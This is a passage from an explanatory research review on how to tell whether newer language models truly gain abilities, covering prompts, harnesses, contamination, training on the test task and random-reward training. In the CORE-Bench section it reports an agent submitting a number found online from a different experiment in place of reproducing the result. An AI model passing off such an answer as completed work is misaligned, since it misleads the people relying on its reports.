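In-context learning means picking up a task from the prompt, for example from the solved examples in few-shot prompting. Lu and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, tested how much supposedly emergent abilities depended on it. They gave 22 tasks to models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. Without examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks, one that mainly required remembering facts about Hinduism and one that tested grammar with invented words. Lu and colleagues concluded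 that most of the supposed emergent abilities were in-context learning, and that training models to follow instructions had improved their scores without giving them real reasoning.

Berti and colleagues object that newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 have made Lu and colleagues' findings less relevant. The newer models' high scores don't contradict those findings about older models, but they do make it doubtful that the conclusion applies to language models in general. To find out what changed, researchers would have to test old and new models both with and without examples. If an older model succeeds only with examples and a newer one succeeds without them, the newer model may have gained only the ability to understand an instruction without examples.

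The same prompt can therefore be a harder test for a model without post-training, which may simply continue the text of the question. Yue and colleagues gave their models without post-training no examples, to keep the comparison clean, and those models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. That probably lowered their scores when they had few attempts, which makes it more striking that they caught up with more attempts. A fairer comparison would test every model with and without examples and report both scores.

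### How much help is too much

If researchers keep adding help until an older model succeeds, they can end up supplying the answer themselves. A solved example can be so close to the test question that the model only has to change a number. In a security test, a hint that directs a small model to the faulty code removes the need to search for it. Further training can teach an older model the skill it lacked, even if every model gets the same training.

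Allowing repeated attempts also supplies information, because something has to pick out the right answer. Picking one of 128 attempts provides up to 7 bits (2⁷ = 128). An answer with 30 equally likely values contains only 4.9 bits, so the checker could have supplied all of it. A working program of several hundred lines contains far more than 7 bits, and the model must have supplied nearly all of them. Success after many attempts is therefore stronger evidence of a model's ability in programming than in mathematics problems with short answers.

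Telling a model whether it was right has a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, compared with 9.3 when they did not.

A workable rule is to allow only help that someone could have prepared without knowing the answers or seeing how the models did on the test. Clearer instructions, solved examples of other problems, a calculator and a larger computing budget all qualify, but a hint about a particular question does not. Every model should get the same choice of help, and so should a control that certainly lacks the ability, such as a program that guesses at random. The models' scores should then be compared with the control's score rather than with zero, because a program guessing among 30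 possible answers has a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts.

Giving a model many attempts and using a checker to pick the best one is realistic only if real users would have such a checker. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so the method is realistic in a security test. But a patient who gets 100 different answers to a medical question has no such way to tell which one is right.

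## How much of a gain comes from the model, and how much from the prompt or harness?

A new model often comes with a new prompt or harness. Comparing the old system with the new one then measures only the combined gain. There is a single way to divide that gain between the model and the prompt or harness only when neither change affects how much the other helps, which is rarely the case.

### Why the split depends on the order

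Suppose a researcher tests an old and a new model with an old and a new prompt, in the two-by-two design described earlier.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 54 |
| New model | 60 | 75 |

The total gain is 25 points, from 50 to 75. If the researcher changes the model first, the model adds 10 points and the prompt adds 15. If the researcher changes the prompt first, the prompt adds 4 points and the model adds 21. Both breakdowns are correct. They differ by 11 points because the new prompt adds 15 points with the new model but only 4 with the old one. Those 11 points, called the interaction, appear only when both changes are in place, so they are counted toward whichever change comes second.

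A common compromise is to average over the two orders:

- model: (10 + 21) / 2 = 15.5 points
- prompt: (15 + 4) / 2 = 9.5 points

This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. With two changes, it splits the interaction equally between them. With three changes, such as the model, the prompt and the tools, it requires measuring eight scores and averaging over six orders.

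The average is useful when someone has to divide the total gain and has no reason to prefer either order. For example, a company might use it to share a bonus between the team that trained the model and the team that wrote the prompt. But the average of 15.5 points doesn't predict any customer's gain from the new model, which is 10 points with the old prompt and 21 with the new one. When the interaction is this large, the four scores are more informative than any split of the gain. If one combination can't run, for example because the new prompt is too long for the old model, a researcher should report only the available scores, because the average would depend on an arbitrary choice for the missing one.

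A claim that only the newer model can do something requires a different comparison, between each model's best score. The older model should get the better prompt too, so the comparison here is 54 against 75.

### People who adapt their prompts

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this split with human users in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023, they asked people to reproduce a target picture with one of OpenAI's image generators, and they analysed the results of 1,893 participants. Each person had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts and didn't know which model they were using. The best-performing fifth earned a bonus. Because the same prompt produces a different image each time, the researchers generated ten images per prompt, used a neural network to measure how similar each was to the target, and averaged the scores.

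People using DALL-E 3 reproduced a target image more closely than people using the older DALL-E 2. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2. This produced 51% of the improvement, which they attributed to the model. They attributed the other 49% to users adjusting their prompts to DALL-E 3 by trial and error. Participants were randomly assigned to a model, so the two groups should have been about equally good at writing prompts at the start.

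The 51% is the model's share when the model changes first. For the other order, a researcher has to give DALL-E 2 the prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 3. If those prompts work no better there than the old ones, the model's share rises to 100%. The formula that Jahani and colleagues use to explain their experiment shows why there is no natural division:

quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the user's effort. The formula multiplies the three, so a user who makes no effort gets nothing from any model.

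A third group used DALL-E 3 in its default form, in which OpenAI's service had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt, usually with more detail, without the users' knowledge. This step in the harness removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. A researcher who compared the two generations through the default service would have found less than half of the improvement.

### Prompts that stop helping, or never did

The best prompt for one model can be a poor one for its successor. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared two prompts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One asked the model to think step by step. The other told it to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbade it to use common sense or any fact not stated in the problem.

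| Model | Problems | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion". In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests because a quarter of them will not come. The answer is 12 bags, but with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and answered 9. The strict rules prevented this mistake. Khan says the same rules caused new errors in GPT-5 because it took the wording too literally.

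In the tests with 100 problems, GPT-5 scored 6 points higher than GPT-4o with the step-by-step prompt, but the two models tied under the strict rules. A researcher who had tuned the prompt on GPT-4o and then kept it fixed, as a backbone ablation requires, would have found no improvement from switching to GPT-5. Averaging over the two orders makes little sense here because it would credit the strict rules with a 1-point gain, when they raised GPT-4o's score by 4 points and lowered GPT-5's by 2.

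The strict prompt's harm to GPT-5 is better established than its benefit to GPT-4o. GPT-5 solved 31 fewer of the 1,317 problems with the strict prompt, a difference of nearly three standard errors. The scoring program also looked first for the words "Final Answer", which only the strict prompt asked for, so any bias in the scoring should have favoured that prompt. GPT-4o's gain comes from four problems. If the prompts were equally good, four such problems would all favour the same prompt one time in eight. There is also some doubt about the newer model's identity, because Khan lists it as a preview of GPT-5 dated October 2024, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

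People can also credit a prompt for something the model already does. In April 2025, Kelsey Piper discovered that OpenAI's o3 was surprisingly good at working out where a photograph was taken. Piper used a long prompt, built up by asking o3 after each mistake how it could have avoided that mistake. Many people tried the prompt, were impressed, and concluded that it had unlocked a new ability.

Goedecke later ran the missing comparison between the long, famous prompt and a basic one, for about $15, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*. On 200 photographs, o3's median error was 83 km with the basic prompt and 102 km with the famous one. It placed 58 photographs within 25 km of the correct location with the basic prompt and 59 with the famous one, so the famous prompt probably made little difference. The photographs came from public collections that o3 may have seen in training,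 but this applies equally to both prompts.

Goedecke also tested two newer models with the basic prompt. The median error was 163 km for GPT-5.4 and 157 km for GPT-5.5, so o3 did better than both. A prompt written for the newer models might narrow the gap.

### Three harnesses and a failed prediction

The choice of harness can change an agent's score far more than these prompts did. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Its tasks involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model attempted each question three times in each harness.

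In the simplest harness, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second gives the model three roles: a planner, an actor that does the work, and a rater that reviews it. In the third, the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Starace registered several predictions before collecting the data, including that the strongest models would depend least on the harness.

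The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst harness. Many of the Claude runs crashed because of a software fault, so the table has two figures for the harder questions.

| Model | Easier questions, crashes excluded | Harder questions, crashes excluded | Harder questions, crashes counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
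| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap between ReAct and the three-role harness shrank from Haiku, the weakest Claude model, to Opus, the strongest, as Starace had predicted. On the harder ones, Opus had the largest gap once the crashes were excluded, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. A statistical test confirmed that the effect of the harness varied between models, but not in the predicted pattern.

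The 28 points are probably an overestimate of the effect of the harness's structure. The crashes happened when Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages returned an error, so the excluded runs may have been harder than average. ReAct also had a web browser instead of the search tool used in the other two harnesses, and it had no text editor. Opus gained about equally from the two planning harnesses, which had the same tools, so the tools may explain much of its improvement over ReAct. But structure clearly matters for some models. On the easier questions, Haiku did much worse with the complete plan than with the three roles, although the tools were the same.

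With this few questions, the best and worst of three equally good harnesses would typically differ by a few points, so the figures for GPT-5.5 may be little more than chance. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, partly to save money. A harness that makes the model plan may help less when the model already reasons at length before acting.

Changing the harness could also change which model scored higher. On the harder questions, with the crashes excluded, Opus scored 56% and Gemini 69% with ReAct, but Opus scored 84% and Gemini 75% with the three roles. If the crashes count as wrong answers, Opus scores only about 70% with the three roles and still trails Gemini.

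### One upgrade, three different gains

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports even larger differences on CORE-Bench v1.1. In each of its 39 tasks, an agent must reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. The last column of the table gives the score with the model developer's own harness, which is Claude Code for Opus and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4.

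| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 raised the score by 18 points in CORE-Agent, by less than 3 points (a single task) in Claude Code, and not at all in OpenCode. Reasoning settings differed between some of these runs, which may explain part of the variation. Still, a test in only one harness could have shown anything from a large gain to none.

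GPT-5.4's low score in CORE-Agent comes partly from how it worked there. It read the answer off an image of a figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of its Codex CLI runs. Across all the models, reading a figure worked well after the original code had run properly, but only about half the time as a last resort after the agent had given up on that code.

One task shows why it is hard to attribute such a failure to either the model or the harness alone. The harness, CORE-Agent, had created data links that pointed to the wrong place. GPT-5.4 left the links alone, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 met the same kind of fault, deleted the links and made new ones. The harness caused the fault, but whether it was fixed depended on the model. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and harness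 are "not cleanly separable".

If a task counts as solved when a model succeeds in any of its harnesses, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 both score 100%. Counting this way amounts to giving a model several attempts, so it overestimates what either would achieve in practice. It does show that the older Opus could solve every task on this benchmark, although only the newer one solved them all in CORE-Agent.

### Models trained with a particular harness

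Some models do better in one harness because they were trained on data collected with it. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compares open models before and after further training on software repair. Developers usually collect the data for such training with a harness called OpenHands. The table gives SWE-bench Verified results for two models trained that way and the models they started from.

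| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| After SWE-Lego training | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| After Nebius training | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Both trained models did worse in every other harness. The SWE-Lego model scored only 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode could not read the format of its commands. Thangarajah and colleagues argue that training ties a model to its harness, since the original models vary less from one harness to another. The original models do vary less in percentage points, but their scores were lower to begin with. The original Qwen3-32B lost nearly three quarters of its score between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, a bigger proportional drop than that of either trained model in the table.

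Measuring what training added within each harness is more informative. The Nebius training added 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19 in Claude Code, 8 in OpenCode and 6 in mini-swe-agent, so most of the gain seen in OpenHands was missing in the last two. The SWE-Lego training added more in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. Across the study's four trained models, training raised the score in 15 of 16 model-harness combinations. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to other harnesses, but testing only in OpenHands would often have exaggerated it. A comparison between generations can exaggerate improvement in the same way if the newer model was trained in the researcher's harness and the older one was not.

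Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that the way a model plans its work is the main thing that fails to carry over. To test how much planning matters, they ran Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code with and without a separate plan. It solved 42.8% of tasks without one, 48.2% with a plan it wrote itself and 57.8% with a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A better plan can thus substantially improve a weaker model's results, although the planner could explore the code at length beforehand, and its plan may have included some of what it found. The experiment does not show that planning explains the losses in the table, because Qwen3-Coder-30B was not one of the models with those losses.

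DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is much less sensitive to the harness. DeepSeek (2026) ran the model in eight configurations, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and three modes of its own harness. Scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and from 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. DeepSeek attributes the model's low sensitivity to the variety of tools and formats in its training data. That may be right, but training on many formats did not prevent a large gap for another model in the *DCAS* study, Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, which scored 50.8% in Claude Code and 15.6% in mini-swe-agent.

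Across eight configurations spanning several harnesses, V4.1-Flash's lowest score on DeepSWE was 11 points above the 54.4% scored by DeepSeek's previous model, V4-Flash. This is good evidence that most of the gain comes from the model, though DeepSeek reports only one score for V4-Flash, which might have done better in another harness. The lead over competitors is less secure, because V4.1-Flash beat the scores that DeepSeek lists for Claude Opus 5 (74.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0%) in only one of the eight configurations.

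### Two setups for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

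OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and to work from a summary when a record gets too long. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that it uses one standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

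ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its reasoning and summarises long games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives these scores for different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
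|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference, but only because the score was already close to 100%.

Many reports of GPT-6 Astra's release compared its 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. If the model is changed before the harness, it accounts for 55 of the 92 points between those scores, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. Calculating the model's share with the harness changed first requires GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the adapter on the same games. The nearest available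 figure is OpenAI's 38.3%, which would give the model about 62 points. That score comes from the public games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol also did better with the official harness, so the model's share may be higher. In either order, the newer model accounts for more than half of the gain.

The same mixture appears in ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. The 7.78% for GPT-5.6 comes from the Standard harness, while the 99.95% for GPT-6 is far above the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra reached with that harness. For the leading models of November 2026, the list gives 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the 2-point gap is weak evidence of which model plays better. Scores from the Standard harness would probably separate the two more clearly, because GPT-6 Astra was much further from the maximum on it.

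## Has the newer model gained an ability, or was it trained for the test?

Even with the same prompt and harness, a newer model may score higher because its developer trained it on the test's questions or on many similar ones. If the training data contains the test's own questions or answers, which is called contamination, the score partly measures memory. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes a milder problem called training on the test task, in which the training data resembles the test's format or subject but does not include its questions. A model trained this way is like a pupil who has worked through dozens of past papers but has not seen the exam.

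Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the test task as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but some models get much more of it than others. Developers began to mention such practices in their technical reports in late 2023. The Qwen and OLMo 1.7 teams put instruction data into the initial training text, and the StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its data to look like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures did best on benchmarks.

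### The same practice for 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split 56 open models into those from before and after November 2023. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and no post-training. The researchers tested them on MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), estimated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and fitted this formula:

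accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

- r is the score from guessing
- C is the training compute, c is the threshold on the same logarithmic scale, and α is how steeply accuracy rises above it
- N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones

The term θ is therefore the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models (trained them further) on the same practice material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. The same practice also reduced the gap on five harder benchmarks, though the researchers had not designed it for them.

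| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage (points) | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | about 0 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | about 0 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 1.4 | about 0 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | about 0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5, not significant |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The fine-tuning settings may have happened to suit the older models. To check, the researchers chose the learning rate that gave each newer model its best MMLU score and left the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models went from half a point behind to half a point ahead, and neither difference was significant.

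### Recreating the gap

If practice explains the newer models' advantage, giving practice to some older models and not others should produce a similar gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning copies of the larger pre-November models and comparing them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the gaps between the older and newer models. When both the copies and the originals then received further practice, the difference fell to about half a point.

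Another experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) are usually scored by calculating the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, without listing the options in the prompt. In this format, the newer models were no better than the older ones. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Contamination does not easily explain this, since the questions and answers were the same in both formats. Training on the MMLU material removed the lead.

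Removing the lists of options from MMLU also reduced the newer models' advantage, from about 7 points to less than 1. Most of that advantage therefore came from greater skill at multiple-choice tests rather than greater knowledge.

### Thresholds that move with practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tracked the threshold while they fine-tuned the older models.

| Practice examples | MMLU threshold (operations) | GSM8K threshold (operations) |
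|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | not given |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| 320,000 | not given | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

On MMLU, the threshold moved from roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M, which has about a seventeenth of the parameters. The scoring rule can't explain the shift, because the researchers used ordinary accuracy throughout. For models given no practice, switching to the Brier score hadn't removed the sharp rise on MMLU.

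The Pythia models show how misleading the original threshold could be. Before the practice, no Pythia model did better than guessing on either test, while the newer Qwen 1.5 models did well. Afterwards, the scores of Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 all rose with compute along much the same line.

### Having an ability and being able to learn it

Equal fine-tuning shows that the older models could acquire the skill, but not that they already had it. Similarly, someone who passes a driving test after thirty lessons could not necessarily drive before the first one.

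On MMLU, there is good evidence that the older models already had most of the ability. Changing the format closed the gap without further training, so they must have known about as much as newer models with the same compute. There is no comparable evidence for GSM8K, where 600,000 mathematics examples could have taught the models to solve problems they previously could not. After 64,000 examples, the threshold had fallen 23-fold on MMLU but only fivefold on GSM8K, as one would expect if the MMLU practice mainly taught a format and the GSM8K practice taught some mathematics.

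If so, the newer models really could do something on GSM8K that the older ones could not. But the experiment refutes the idea that this required a better kind of model, because training on the task, which any developer could have added, was enough.

Researchers could separate format from content more directly by fine-tuning the older model on questions about an unrelated subject in the same format as the test. If the older model then matches the newer one, it lacked only familiarity with the format. The amount of training also matters, because a model that catches up after a few hundred examples has probably learned less from them than one that needs several hundred thousand.

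The conclusion that practice caused the gap also depends on two assumptions. The first is that fine-tuning a finished model works much like mixing the same material into its original training. The second is that the models got enough practice that more would make no difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provide some support for the first. A program given only a model's compute and GSM8K score could tell newer models from older ones 74% of the time, but from fine-tuned older ones only 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

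The comparison is also at equal compute. Developers often use more compute for a new generation, and the formula deliberately excludes any ability gained that way. About a sixth of the original improvement in the best scores available for a given amount of compute remained. The remaining gap on MMLU Pro may be partly because most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU Pro questions have ten. With six wrong options removed from each question, the gap after fine-tuning was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

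The newest of these models date from mid-2024. Another 36 models with post-training gave similar results, but all the benchmarks consist of questions with short answers. The study therefore can't show how much of the progress since mid-2024, especially in agents that work for hours, comes from training on similar tasks.

### When the weights or the training data are closed

Equal fine-tuning requires access to every model's weights and suitable practice material. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that the material may be expensive or unavailable, and that correcting for a developer's private task data would be difficult. Outsiders can come closer when developers offer fine-tuning as a service, but they cannot ensure that two companies train their models the same way.

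A researcher without access to the weights can still test the same knowledge in different formats: as a multiple-choice question, as a short written answer and as one step in a longer task. If the newer model leads only in the format that popular benchmarks use, practice with that format is a likely explanation. Solved examples in the prompt also give an older model some practice, though far less than hundreds of thousands of training examples would.

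Researchers can use open models to check whether training on a task closes the gap between an older model and a newer one. They could fine-tune Qwen3.5 and a downloadable version of Qwen3.8 on the same recordings of successful runs of the robot tasks described earlier. If Qwen3.5 caught up, a similar gap between two closed models would be weaker evidence of a new ability, although the closed models might still differ for other reasons.

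### Random rewards that worked on Qwen

Training can also produce gains that appear in only one family of models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally rewards right answers. The study replaced this reward with increasingly useless ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

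| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a random half of answers) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards mostly stayed about the same or got worse.

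Shao and colleagues found a partial explanation: Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python code as part of its working in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Random-reward training raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. The researchers could also encourage code without training, by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score by 15 points but lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

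A different prompt therefore produced much of the gain without any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that even an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers on reinforcement learning. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one when the untrained one is given a few solved examples, which requires no training. A fair test would run both models with both prompts.

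### Memorised problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the random-reward gains mainly to contamination. They gave each model the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

| Problem set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
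| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

When shown only the first part of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems but only 2% of the new LiveMathBench problems. This is strong evidence that many of the MATH-500 problems were in its training data. The test requires only the model's written output, so outsiders can also try it on closed models. However, a model that fails to complete a problem may still have seen it in training.

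Mingqi Wu and colleagues tested whether random rewards work without contamination by generating new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, but random ones gave at most small, unstable gains. They conclude that this rules out Qwen's strength in mathematics as the explanation. That conclusion is too strong, because novelty isn't the only difference between long decimal calculations and competition problems. They also had to reward nearly right answers because exact ones were so rare.

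A closer comparison is between the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, the American competition. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, no reward except the one for correct answers added more than 4.5 points. With 30 problems a year, each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the difference is only suggestive. But it fits the pattern in the table, where Qwen could complete some problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

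### Why random rewards do anything

It is still unclear how random rewards lead a model to use code or recall memorised answers. The training method, GRPO, makes rewarded answers more likely and unrewarded ones less likely, so random rewards should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a probability. If the limit is 20% and a token has a probability of 0.85, the ceiling is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never applies. A token at 0.5 reaches its ceiling at 0.6, so clipping may favour whatever the model was already likely to write.

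In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also calculate that the effect of clipping is far too small to matter. They think strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most of a model's answers are already right. A version of Llama trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model also improved with random rewards, so the effect is not unique to Qwen. This doesn't rule out contamination, because both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of having seen MATH-500.

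*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2, from before and after a short period of extra training, and gave both the same answers to learn from and the same random rewards. The outcomes still differed, so something in the models' earlier training must affect what random rewards do. The algorithm also matters, since Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that some alternatives to GRPO left performance flat under random rewards, as one would expect. A recent review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), considers the cause unresolved.

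### Methods tested on one backbone

A gain on one model family is poor evidence that a training method works in general. Many papers on reinforcement learning had relied mainly on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods, one of which trains on a single example, and found that they worked consistently on Qwen but often did not improve models from other families.

The same problem affects claims that a method works only with newer models, so researchers should test at least two generations from each of two model families. For training methods, a run with random rewards is a useful control. In the MATH-500 experiment, training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, but that was only 7.7 points more than the gain from random rewards.

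### New and private tests

*Checking the Checkers* warns that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful. For a comparison between generations, the questions should be newer than both models' training data. Questions published between the two models' training cutoffs make the comparison worse, because only the newer model could have memorised them. Testing both models on old and new questions of similar difficulty also helps. If the newer model leads by 20 points on the old questions and 5 on the new ones, contamination may account for most of its lead on the old ones.

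Private tests achieve much the same without constant rewriting. AISI's hacking tasks, for example, were private, so the newer models probably didn't do better because of published solutions. Differences between public and private scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public ARC-AGI-3 games than in the official evaluation, even with the same harness. This could be because it had practiced on the public games or because those games are easier. Testing a model from before the public games came out could help to tell which.

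Using new or private questions does not correct for training on the test task. Access to GPQA's questions is restricted, and MuSR was too recent for contamination to be likely. Newer models still led on both benchmarks in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, but the lead disappeared when older and newer models received the same fine-tuning.

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, for example, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 recordings of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, doing long command-line jobs. They first checked the recordings for overlap with the benchmarks. Qwen's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 improved by 14.2%. If Alibaba had released the fine-tuned model as the next generation of Qwen, a backbone ablation would have shown a clear advance even on a private version of the test.

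Such an advance may still be useful. The fine-tuned model also improved on the other 11 benchmarks, including VitaBench and AutomationBench, which test practical work rather than coding. A gain that extends to tasks unlike the practice material is more likely to reflect a general skill than familiarity with one test. The best check is therefore to give an older model a new test in an unfamiliar format, both before and after it has had the same practice.

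## Do claimed thresholds hold when other researchers retest them?

Several research groups have retested three claims about newer or larger models: that only recent models can use meaningless text to work out an answer silently, that the most capable models are best at noticing changes to their own internal activity, and that only large models can avoid biased answers when told to. The first claim was roughly right about when the ability appeared, but not all newer models have it. Retests have put the other two thresholds far from where they were first reported.

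### Answering without visible reasoning

Language models usually do better at mathematics when they write out their working. Researchers can stop them from doing so by requiring an immediate answer, and can then put filler, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Filler contains no information about the problem, but the model processes every token through all its layers, so extra tokens let it do more calculations in parallel. The number of layers is fixed, so the extra tokens don't allow a longer sequence of steps.

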